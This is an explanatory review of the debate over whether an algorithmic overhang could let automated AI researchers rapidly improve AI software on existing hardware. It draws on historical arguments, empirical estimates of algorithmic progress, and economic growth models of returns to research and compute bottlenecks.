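# Is there an algorithmic overhang that human-level AI could exploit to improve itself rapidly?

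## What is an algorithmic overhang, and why do people disagree about it?

An algorithmic overhang is unused room to improve AI software on existing hardware. Forecasters care about it because software can change much faster than hardware. A new chip factory takes years to build, while a company can use a better training method on the chips it already owns. If the overhang is large, AI systems that can do AI research might quickly find and use it, making AI far more capable before anyone had made a new chip. People have argued since the 1960s about whether something like this could happen, mostly without using the word "overhang".

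### The terms

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Software here means everything else that makes AI better: algorithms, data, training methods and the tools around a model. Software efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. If a model takes 100 units of compute to train this year and an equally capable one takes 50 next year, software efficiency has doubled. Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by software efficiency, so doubling either one doubles effective compute.

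Efficiency also matters when a model runs. A company might have enough chips to run a million AI researchers, each about as good as a human one. If its engineers find a way to run the same model on half the compute, the same chips can run two million. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by the research group Forethought, expresses this generally as AI labour equals compute multiplied by efficiency. The two million researchers can then look for further savings, which creates a feedback loop. They are no smarter than the first million, so Forethought calls this an explosion of efficiency or labour. It treats this as a lower bound on what AI researchers might do, since they could also work on making AI smarter.

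Such a loop might start with full automation of AI research, the point at which AI systems can do all the research work of an AI company's human staff. It might end in a software intelligence explosion, a large acceleration of AI progress that comes from AI improving AI software, without growth in hardware.

A hardware overhang, unlike an algorithmic one, occurs when chips are already plentiful by the time the key algorithm arrives. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described one in *Hard takeoff* (2008). He pointed out that processors of the day ran at two billion cycles a second, while neurons fire perhaps a hundred times a second, but nobody knew how to make the processors think. Whoever found the algorithm could immediately run it at great speed on as many machines as they could rent.

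Writers do not use the two terms consistently. The blog post *[Prediction] We are in an Algorithmic Overhang, Part 2* describes what the definitions above call a hardware overhang. It concludes that a missing theoretical insight, rather than data, hardware or programming effort, is holding back superintelligence. It gives better than even odds that, once someone has the insight, a start-up could build a superintelligence on off-the-shelf chips.

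### The case for a large overhang

The argument for runaway self-improvement goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine, one far better than any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. But in this much-quoted passage he doesn't say how much better each machine would be than its designer, and whether improvement runs away depends on that.

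*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) makes this the central question and frames it using k, a number from nuclear physics. In a pile of uranium, k is the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out. In the first reactor, in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. If self-improvement has a k below 1, each gain in intelligence leads to a smaller one and the process dies out. If k is slightly above 1, AI speeds up growth as past inventions have, and if k is far above 1, intelligence grows explosively.

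Yudkowsky expects the explosion, and *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2008), a post from his debate with the economist Robin Hanson, explains why by analogy to a bond. An owner who spends the interest collects ten dollars a year, so the total collected grows linearly, while one who buys more bonds with it gets compound growth. Human researchers have so far resembled the spender, because nothing they discover makes their own brains work better. An AI that rewrites its own algorithms would resemble the reinvestor, because its improvements would help it make further ones. Yudkowsky thought this process would either stall or accelerate sharply within weeks or hours, since steady progress at a human pace would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

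An AI that improves itself that quickly has no time to wait for new chips, so its gains have to come from unused potential in existing hardware. In another post of the period, *What I think, if not why*, the self-improving AI rises to "near the limits of their current hardware". The 2013 paper likewise assumes large gains from computing power that the AI already has or can rent.

Yudkowsky expects that much slack mostly because of human evolution. Natural selection finds better brains by blindly trying small genetic changes. If better minds became steeply harder to find, each step up should have taken far longer than the one before. But in the fossil record, the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Human intelligence did not require enormous hardware either, since a human brain has about four times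 the volume of a chimpanzee's.

A subtler argument concerns brain size. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. If a mutation let a brain do the same work with fewer neurons, and extra thinking brought little benefit, selection would favour a smaller brain that thought just as well and used less energy. Hominid brains grew instead. Yudkowsky infers that better algorithms had made additional brain tissue more valuable, so that improvements in software and hardware reinforced each other.

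This is suggestive, but it concerns evolution's blind search through primate brains, so it is only loosely relevant to engineers improving neural networks. As Yudkowsky grants, selection for intelligence probably grew stronger over the period, which could hide a rise in the difficulty of improving it.

Chess offers some evidence of an overhang. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, ran at 11.8 billion floating-point operations per second and had a rating of around 2,700. About a decade later, the program Deep Rybka 3 reached 3,202 on a desktop processor running at 2.4 billion operations per second. Since a machine with a fifth of the speed played far better chess, most of the room for that improvement must have existed in 1997, but human programmers needed years to use it. Skeptics of an overhang can also cite chess, because a fixed chess program needs exponentially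 more compute for each equal increase in rating.

### Would one system race ahead?

Hanson thought the historical record was a reason to watch for a transition within the next century to economic growth a hundred or a thousand times faster. But he doubted that one project could leave everyone else behind.

Hanson's *Wrapping Up* (2008) distinguishes a system's architecture, its few most important and least modular features, from its content, the many small parts that developers can add or swap. If AI improves mainly by accumulating content, and developers share standards and sell to one another, the whole industry may grow very fast together. One project could pull far ahead of the others only if architecture matters most and deep insights come in quick succession. Hanson considers twenty such insights, each of which doubles a system's effectiveness and so helps it find the next. Together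 they would make the system about a million times more effective, which Hanson still thinks is nowhere near enough. *Is the City-ularity Near?* (Hanson, 2010) compares minds to cities. It argues that New York is worth trillions because thousands of details fit together, and that no theorist could design a city vastly better than all others.

Yudkowsky answered in *True Sources of Disagreement* (2008) that Hanson's models include more and cheaper human-like workers, but not faster or smarter ones. He argued that ten thousand researchers cannot do in a year what a hundred could do in a century, and that four chimpanzees are not equivalent to one human. Hanson later replied, in a comment on the 2013 paper, that leaving a factor out of a model doesn't mean the modeler thinks it is negligible.

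A shorter reply from the same exchange, more relevant to an overhang, is that AIs could pull ahead of humans as a group even if no AI pulled ahead of the others. Many small efficiency gains can also add up to as large an overhang as one major insight, and a company with a million AI researchers could look for many of them at once. Hanson's objection is a good argument against a single system taking over the world, but a much weaker one against a large overhang.

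### Would weaker AI have used the gains already?

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018) argues in *Takeoff speeds* that a slightly worse version of a thing is easier to build than the thing itself, so before anyone has an AI that matches human researchers, someone will have one that falls a little short and is already changing the world. Applied to an overhang, this argument implies that people working with weaker AI will have taken the easy gains before human-level AI arrives. Progress would speed up earlier and more smoothly, and the first human-level system would have no large stock of easy improvements left to exploit.

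Christiano's "slow takeoff" is slow only compared with a fast takeoff. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he defines it as the economy doubling over some four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval. Doubling in four years means growing about 19% a year, whereas Yudkowsky put the world economy's doubling time in 2013 at roughly fifteen years.

Yudkowsky could answer that smooth causes can have abrupt effects. In a uranium pile, k is the average number of new fissions each fission causes. Raising k only slightly, from 0.9994 to 1.0006, turns a reaction that dies out into one that keeps growing. *Hard takeoff* suggests that intelligence may have a similar threshold. Human and chimpanzee brains are built on much the same plan, yet only humans do science, so perhaps a last few changes make a mind generally capable. Yudkowsky calls this evidence only a "light suggestion", and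 expects the real jump when an AI understands the theory of AI well enough to rewrite the textbook.

Christiano's premise seems more plausible in an industry where rich companies compete for every saving. AlphaFold also supports his view. In the explosion scenario in Yudkowsky's 2013 paper, an AI solves protein structure prediction after a burst of self-improvement, but Google DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved that problem in 2020 without any self-improvement. Still, continuous progress uses up an overhang only if weaker AI has time to exploit it. If systems go from modestly useful to human-level within a year or two, much of the overhang could remain.

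### Do the returns run out?

François Chollet, a deep-learning researcher, published "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" in 2017. The blog post *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes his summary, in which he argues that general intelligence does not exist, that human intelligence sits largely in civilisation rather than in the brain, and that the present bottleneck is "our environment, not our brain". If so, a better brain would achieve little on its own. Mind Matters (2018) reports that Chollet expects progress to stay linear, as in other sciences.

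In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky responded to Chollet's complaint that believers in an intelligence explosion treat intelligence as a kind of superpower. He argued that "superpower" is a fair description of human intelligence from a chimpanzee's point of view. This is an effective reply to the claim that intelligence hardly matters, but it doesn't address the narrower worry that a clever AI would still have to wait for the results of its experiments.

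The philosopher David Thorstad makes the fullest case for diminishing returns in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed to double chip capacity rose eighteenfold. Replacing human researchers with AI does not remove this difficulty, because the problems themselves get harder. Thorstad adds that exponential growth in compute has produced only linear gains in chess, Go and weather prediction.

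Thorstad also asks what evidence could show that high returns last. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that small differences in ability produce large differences in what people design. His example was Turing, who helped invent the computer, while the average person designed nothing of the kind. Thorstad objects that this is one example from the very start of computing, when every easy idea was still available.

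The chip figures can also support the opposite conclusion. By Thorstad's own count, the number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022. If the researchers had been programs running on those chips, their numbers could have grown far faster than the difficulty of improving the chips did. Yudkowsky made the same point in 2013, arguing that if humans can make steady progress as the problems get harder, researchers who speed up with each advance should make faster and faster progress. Software research may yield smaller gains than chip research has, and only data on software can settle that.

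Thorstad also argues against a very strong claim, that AI will become orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more intelligent than the average human. Thorstad concedes that diminishing returns may not seriously hinder research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. An overhang could matter a great deal well before it made AI that intelligent.

### What has changed since, and what remains in dispute

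Yudkowsky has shifted on several points. An early Yudkowsky slogan asked what happens to the doubling of computing power once computers do the research, but by 2008 Yudkowsky found it "horrifyingly naive". In 2008 Yudkowsky's timescale was "weeks or hours", but by 2013 Yudkowsky allowed that an AI might spend months or years improving itself before it counted as superintelligent. Yudkowsky's biggest reason in 2008 to expect a sharp break with the past was self-improvement. MIRI's 2017 reply to Chollet called it "only one input", because Go programs had just improved at startling speed without it. Events have also overtaken part of Hanson's picture. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recalls that Hanson expected gradual change, like the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Hanson's preferred scenario in 2008 also had software copies of scanned human brains doing the work,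 but trained neural networks arrived first.

Three disputes remain. One is about how much room algorithms have to improve. Evidence from brains and chess programs is suggestive, but the answer has to come from the algorithms that AI companies use now.

People also disagree about whether AI labour can find algorithmic improvements faster than they become harder to find. Thorstad argues that good ideas get harder to find as research proceeds, while Yudkowsky argues that gains can compound when they are reinvested in further research. The relevant measure is the returns to research, or r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

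The last question is whether something other than labour limits the pace. If AI speeds up nine-tenths of a process without limit and the remaining tenth not at all, the whole process runs at most ten times faster. In AI research, the bottleneck could be experiment compute, which is used to test ideas rather than for the final training run. With a fixed stock of chips, two million researchers would each have at most half the experiment compute that one million would.

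## How much more efficient could AI algorithms become on the same hardware?

Researchers can't directly observe how much algorithms could still improve, but they can measure how fast software has improved so far and work out what produced the gains. They can also compare today's training methods with the human brain, which seems to learn far more from far less data.

### How fast has software improved?

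To estimate software efficiency, researchers collect each model's training compute, scores on tests of ability, and release date. They can pick a level of ability, find the model that reached it with the least compute at each date, and fit a trend line to the results. They can also fit one equation relating ability, compute and time to all the models together. Anson Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI used both methods in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They looked at pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and found that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability fell about threefold each year between 2012 and 2023.

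Ho's more recent essay, *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), gives a best guess that efficiency grows 10-fold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. This figure also covers post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant or a problem solver. The range is wide because the data are poor. Companies often keep their training compute secret, and models soon reach top scores on the tests. Extrapolating from a few models can also give absurd answers. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. If that continued for a year, efficiency would rise 5^12-fold, or about 244 million times. Fitting one equation avoids this problem but assumes that every company has equally good software at any given date. Ho acknowledges that dropping this assumption could make the estimated growth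 rate up to nine times slower.

The highest serious estimate is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by Aaron Scher of MIRI (2025). It covers only how quickly the compute needed to reach an ability falls after some model has first reached it. For models released between 2023 and 2025, a weighted average across ability levels gives a fall of about 60-fold a year, while the median level gives 16-fold. The average depends heavily on one level, where the fitted line falls 30,000-fold a year. Without that level, Scher's own weights would give about 25-fold. When Scher removed Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, two wasteful models that a commenter suspected were behind the result, the average fell to 44-fold and the median did not change. Overall, Scher expected a 20-fold fall over the following year, with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

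Catching up to the best AI models is easier than surpassing them, partly because of distillation, which means training a small model on a larger model's outputs. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's performance for about 3% of the training compute. But the larger model had to be trained first, and distillation does little to improve the world's best model. A company whose AI is already at the frontier therefore can't count on efficiency gains of 60 times a year.

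Estimates of algorithmic progress are much lower when they are based on reaching a fixed and modest target. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) states that algorithmic progress cut the training needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. The paper does not show how this figure was derived, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Steven Byrnes, 2026) offers a rough check. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train, and a recent open project called nanochat matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73. Byrnes attributes a factor of about 6 in that 600-fold saving to cheaper hardware, which leaves a factor of about 100, or a little under 2 times a year.

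### How much of this was better data?

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If software efficiency had grown tenfold each year, it would have grown about a millionfold in that time. Ho points out that the two designs don't look different enough to explain such a large gain.

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, thinks most algorithmic progress has come from better training data. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) compares Meta's Llama 2 with Alibaba's later Qwen3, which has practically the same architecture but performs far better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions. Millidge likens Qwen3 to a child whose parents have prepared it for one exam since birth. Spending on data also supports this view, since Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell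 human-made training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion. Millidge admits that the argument rests on experience rather than measurement, and proposes training old and new architectures on old and new data to see which change matters more.

Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han (2026) ran roughly that experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took a published model recipe and a public collection of text for each period from 2019 to 2025, trained models on many combinations of the two, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With 10^19 FLOP of training compute, newer data alone made training 12 times more efficient, and newer recipes alone made it 3.7 times more efficient. Changing both made it about 15 times more efficient over the six years, or 1.57 times a year. Multiplying the two separate gains would give 44 times, so some of the savings seem to overlap.

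This supports Millidge for small models, but it may not hold for large ones. A small model has little capacity, so removing junk from its training text helps it a lot. A large model has room for the junk and may lose more from having less text to train on. Patel and Han add that much of the benefit of better recipes came from keeping very large training runs from breaking down, which a small experiment can't detect. They also left out reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes, although they think it produced many of the gains of the last two years.

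Data counts as software, so by definition none of this makes the overhang smaller, but it does change what an AI researcher would have to do to use it. Most of the collections that Patel and Han tested are filtered versions of the same web crawl, and filtering a fixed stock of text can only improve it so much. Further gains would have to come from synthetic text, expert examples and practice environments. Automated researchers might be good at this work, since they can train a small model on each candidate dataset and see what helps. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a shortage of data would slow an explosion without stopping it.

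### Do the gains need ever more compute?

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) offers a different explanation for the high measured rates. The MIT team took a small modern language model and swapped its components for older ones, one at a time, to see how much compute each improvement saved. Most reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes they tested, including the architecture itself, reduced it by a factor of 7.9 together, although multiplying the separate savings would have predicted 21.7.

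They then compared two architectures at a range of sizes. The LSTM, the standard design for language before 2017, reads a text one word at a time. The Transformer, which replaced it, processes a whole passage in parallel. In an earlier version of the paper, which Ho quotes, the modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3×10^16. Extrapolating to 10^23 FLOP gave a gain of over 20,000 times. An improvement like this, which saves a larger factor of compute in larger training runs, is called scale-dependent.

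The researchers found another gain in how developers divide compute between a bigger model and more training text. Until 2022 many followed a rule by Jared Kaplan and colleagues that favoured bigger models. The "Chinchilla" rule, which replaced it, is to increase both equally, and the benefit of switching grows with the size of the training run. In the revised paper, Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to 1.3×10^22 FLOP, their figure for 2023, and get a total efficiency gain of 3,360 times. That is roughly the product of 352 from the switch to Transformers, 3.7 from the Chinchilla rule and 2.6 from everything else.

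If this is right, much of what looked like a steady stream of inventions was companies getting more out of two old ones by buying more chips. Cunningham and colleagues show why that matters with a toy formula:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here T is training compute, A is the quality of the algorithms, and min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. Suppose T is 100. Raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A from 100 to a million then adds nothing, because the training run is too small to benefit. If the company doubles T to 200, capability quadruples to 40,000. An observer who expected it only to double would credit the rest to new algorithms, even though nobody had invented any. In a software intelligence explosion T stays fixed, so under this formula even the best AI researchers could not raise capability above T squared.

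The evidence for such a strong effect is thin. The experiments stopped at about 10^18 FLOP for Transformers and below 10^17 for LSTMs, so the result at 10^23 is an extrapolation across at least five orders of magnitude. Small errors compound over that range. Between the two measurements that Ho quotes, the Transformer's advantage grew about 2.6-fold for each tenfold increase in compute. If the true figure were 2, the advantage after five more tenfold increases would be just over a quarter as large. Few people have studied how to train large LSTMs well, and better settings might also narrow the gap. Cunningham and colleagues write that the experiments "show conclusively" that past progress favoured large scales, which seems too strong. Ho takes the idea seriously but avoids relying too heavily on one paper.

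Even if the past pattern is real, it might not continue once compute stops growing. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers found methods suited to large runs because they expected large runs. With a fixed stock of chips, AI researchers would have reason to look for methods that work at the scale they have, as university labs already do to some extent. Ho doubts that such methods are easy to find, because if they were, people would probably have found them already. But the big companies, which have most of the researchers and chips, have had less reason to look.

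Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* quantifies the pessimistic reading. Using the paper's earlier figures, it compares an overall gain of 21,400 times with the gain of only 155 times that would have been available had compute stayed at 10^18 FLOP, almost all of it from the switch to Transformers. But the note also argues that the overhang could be larger, because each increase in compute may make new algorithms worth using. Companies that reach 10^32 FLOP might therefore have many methods to discover that were useless at 10^27. If an intelligence explosion began just after a big build-out of chips, those methods would still be unexplored.

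Data improvements may avoid this problem. Ho notes that AI improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale-dependent algorithms. Ho also raises the possibility that better practice environments alone could drive an intelligence explosion.

### How far away are the limits?

Past rates of improvement can't show where improvement ends. Davidson and Houlden (2025) made the most detailed attempt to estimate that limit, for their simulation in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They conclude that when AI can fully automate AI research, software will still have room to become 6 to 16 orders of magnitude more efficient.

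One estimate compares the compute needed to train an AI with the compute a human brain uses to learn. If the brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP per second, then 30 years of learning, or about 10^9 seconds, takes 10^24 FLOP. The estimate assumes that a company will use 10^28 FLOP to train the first AI that can do all of the company's research. That AI would have needed 10,000 times as much compute as a person to learn the same job, a gap of four orders of magnitude. Because both numbers are uncertain, the estimate widens the gap to a range of two to six orders of magnitude.

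They then ask how much better than a human a learner could be, and multiply seven possible gains:

| Source of the gain | Size of the gain | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Much more experience | 10 to 100,000 times | By the Chinchilla rule, the brain gets far too little data for its size |
| Less irrelevant experience | 3 to 10 times | People spend at most about eight hours a day on focused study |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times | Good explanations speed up learning, and AI could write better ones |
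| No biological constraints | 3 to 100 times | Brain signals are slow, and each synapse learns only from its neighbours |
| Building on human variation | 3 to 10 times | Combining the best human mutations might add 100 IQ points |
| A better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times | Evolution searches blindly and misses good designs |
| Better teamwork | 3 to 10 times | Copies of an AI could share their internal states directly |

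The low figures multiply to about 4 orders of magnitude and the high ones to about 14. Davidson and Houlden cut the upper figure to 10 because some of the gains probably overlap. Adding the gap between AI and the brain gives 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

Nearly every step is a guess. The brain's computing speed is a rough estimate, and the 10^28 FLOP is an assumption. Assuming 10^27 instead would make the gap to the brain ten times smaller with no change in the algorithms. Most of the ranges in the table are judgments about things nobody has measured. The largest gain comes from applying a rule for Transformers to the brain, which might follow a quite different one. The 10^24 FLOP also excludes the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that shaped the brain a baby starts with.

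The low end still deserves some weight, because the brain shows that a physical system can learn a great deal from about 10^24 FLOP, if the estimate of its speed is roughly right. An efficiency gain of six orders of magnitude would take six years at Ho's rate of 10 times a year, and nearly 19 years at the 2.1 times a year in Gundlach and colleagues' revised paper. It would also be far larger than the largest gain Epoch AI had documented, which according to Davidson and Houlden was a factor of 100 over three years, for models at the level of GPT-2.

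### Would it take a different kind of AI?

Byrnes thinks the large gains lie outside language models. Byrnes estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since the Transformer have made training less than 10 times more efficient, excluding gains from data and engineering work such as getting more out of each chip. Byrnes concludes that once people settle on an approach to AI, they soon get close to the best it can do with their data and hardware. That would leave only a modest overhang within language models.

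But Byrnes also expects a new kind of AI to replace them. Byrnes thinks the brain's learning algorithm shows that something far more efficient exists and that nobody has found it yet. Such a system, Byrnes expects, would reach human-level ability from scratch with very little compute and without depending on human-made training data. Researchers could then test ideas quickly and cheaply and would soon approach the new method's limits too, so AI might go from unimpressive to superhuman with little warning.

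The history of language models is weak evidence for this because it is only one case. Byrnes acknowledges that, and also acknowledges having no experience of training such models. Even if the brain shows that a better algorithm exists, researchers may not be close to finding it, and a single discovery may not be enough.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, agrees that language models are the wrong design for human-level AI. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he argued that AI needs to learn how the physical world works, largely from video, and that human-level AI will arrive gradually rather than through one secret discovery. He also estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 10^15 bytes through the eyes, around 50 times the text used to train the largest language models of the time. Davidson and Houlden count only one piece of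 data per second of life. If LeCun's count is closer to the truth, the brain learns from more data than they assume, and the largest gain in their table shrinks.

In October 2026, AI found faster algorithms for three famous problems than most experts had thought possible. Anthropic reported one for the logic problem 3-SAT in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams reported the other two in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. 3SUM asks for three numbers in a list that add up to zero, and APSP (all-pairs shortest paths) asks for the shortest routes between all points in a network. These results concern how running time grows on the hardest inputs, while training efficiency depends on how much a neural network learns from each example and each calculation.

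## If AI did the research, would progress feed on itself or run down?

Once AI does the research, each software improvement makes the automated workforce larger or more capable, which speeds up further progress. But it also uses up an idea that was fairly easy to find, which slows progress down. Economists have modelled these opposing effects in human invention for decades, and most forecasts of a software intelligence explosion use their equation.

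### The growth model

The economist Charles Jones proposed the equation in 1995. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, apply it to AI software as follows:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is software efficiency, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, and E is research effort. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = E^λ / A^β

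The exponent λ measures how well extra researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.7, they make progress only 62% faster, because some of them duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the growth rate halves each time software efficiency doubles, unless research effort grows.

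While humans do the research, E depends on hiring. Once AI does all the research, E is proportional to A, because the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run rises in step with their efficiency. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, because the workforce has doubled, and divides it by 2^β, because the remaining ideas are harder. Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β is above 1. It stays exponential if r is exactly 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

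Tom Davidson, now at Forethought, built an early model of AI progress along these lines for the *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), and credited Carl Shulman with "introducing many of the core ideas". Notation varies between sources. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, written for Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord uses r for 1 + λ − β. Like λ/β, Ord's r is above 1 exactly when growth accelerates, but the two values usually differ. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, for example, λ/β is 2 and Ord's r is 1.3.

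Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of software efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace. After nine doublings and about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's worth of progress at the old pace takes about five weeks.

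With λ = 0.7 and β = 1, software keeps improving, but each doubling takes 23% longer than the last. The first still takes 4.5 months, while the tenth takes about 29 months.

r determines whether growth accelerates, but how fast it accelerates depends on the gap between λ and β. Halving both exponents in the first example leaves r at 1.39, but progress would then take about 32 months to become ten times as fast, rather than 17. This matters because a λ of 1.40 is hard to believe. It implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress, whereas Jones expected crowding to keep λ at or below 1.

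### What are the returns to research?

To estimate r, researchers compare how often software efficiency has doubled with how often research effort has.

The best data come from chess. The developers of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, record every test they run and measure how much each change improves its play. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) used such records in *Estimating Idea Production* to estimate the returns to research. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* reports that they got an r of 0.83 for Stockfish, with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could be above 1. Their median estimates were above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software. But each of those estimates rests on a single average rate of improvement, so they gave Stockfish more weight. They got about 0.25 for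 the whole US economy, so software research seems to have unusually high returns.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made newer estimates in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), using academic publishing as a stand-in for research effort. Their central estimates for three fields of AI range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.21, so its lower end is just above the threshold. The intervals for computer vision (0.73 to 2.09) and reinforcement learning (0.38 to 2.71) include values on both sides of the threshold.

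These intervals leave out several sources of error. A count of language papers misses work in other fields that improved language models, such as the computer vision research that the Transformer's shortcuts between layers drew heavily on. Compute also grew throughout the period, and if some improvements depended on scale, r would be lower with a fixed stock of chips. But most estimates leave out post-training, and including it would raise r. Chan and colleagues add that the estimates use training efficiency, whereas the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently they run. Training efficiency fits the model only if a more capable AI counts as proportionally more researchers, and nobody has shown that it does.

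Davidson and Houlden try to correct for some of these problems one at a time:

| Adjustment | Reason | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| Multiply by 2 | More efficient training gives smarter AI, which may be worth more than extra copies | 2.8 |
| Multiply by 1.45 | The starting point leaves out post-training | 4 |
| Cut by a quarter | Experiment compute would no longer grow | 3 |
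| Multiply by 9/16 | Some past gains depended on ever larger hardware | 1.7 |
| Subtract 0.5 | Returns get worse as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

The final figure is only slightly above 1, and it depends heavily on judgment. The factor of 2 is a compromise between small machine-learning experiments, which suggest 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. Without the two upward adjustments, the final figure would be about 0.4. Davidson and Houlden use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 in their simulation, which seems to reflect the large uncertainty fairly.

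### How fast might it go?

Chan and colleagues start their example at today's pace, but full automation would probably bring an immediate jump. They estimate that OpenAI could generate about 10^13 tokens, or fragments of text, a day. In one set of tests, AI models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the daily total by the tokens used per task gives a workforce equivalent to 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands employed at the leading companies.

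Davidson and Houlden assume a smaller workforce, in which 30 AIs replace each human researcher and each thinks 30 times as fast. This gives 900 times as much labour with no extra compute for experiments. From surveys of AI researchers and some simple economics, they guess that software progress would immediately become 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8. They then run their model many times, varying the size of this jump, the distance to the limits of software, the penalty for working in parallel, and r.

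They conclude that software alone would have about a 60% chance of bringing more than three years of AI progress within one year, and about a 20% chance of bringing more than ten. A year of AI progress here means the total gains of a recent year, from both compute and software. Since they credit software with half of those gains, three years of progress would take six years' worth of software improvement at the recent pace. For comparison, getting from GPT-2 to ChatGPT took about three years.

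Most of the speed in their middle case comes from the initial jump. If software efficiency doubled every three months before full automation, an eightfold jump would cut that to about 11 days. At their median values, the next doubling would be only about 3% shorter. An r below 1 could still bring a dramatic year. With an r of 0.6 and middle values for everything else, their model gives about eleven doublings in the first year, compared with four at the old pace, though progress would be slowing down the whole time.

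Davidson and Houlden say they "don't put much faith in the specific numbers". They assume that nobody pauses to check whether the new systems are safe. Their simulation also starts at full automation, when weaker AI may already have found many of the easy improvements, as Christiano's argument suggests. When they modelled a gradual build-up instead, their broad conclusion held.

### Can labour replace experiments?

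The simple model treats research effort as labour alone, but researchers also need compute to test their ideas. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, enough extra labour can make up for a shortage of compute. If it is below 1, adding researchers can't speed up progress beyond some maximum.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) find that the usual condition on r for a software intelligence explosion applies if the elasticity is above 1. If it is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. That is hard to believe, because human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

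They then tried to measure the elasticity at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, using 27 yearly observations. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. If companies responded by using far more compute per employee, that would suggest one can readily replace the other. This approach gives an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean labour could replace compute fairly easily.

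Their other approach counts experiments rather than raw compute. As AI models grow, a realistic test of a new idea may have to grow too, so Whitfill and Wu divided each company's research compute by the compute it used for training. The price of an experiment close to the size of the largest models rose faster than wages over the decade. The resulting elasticity is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

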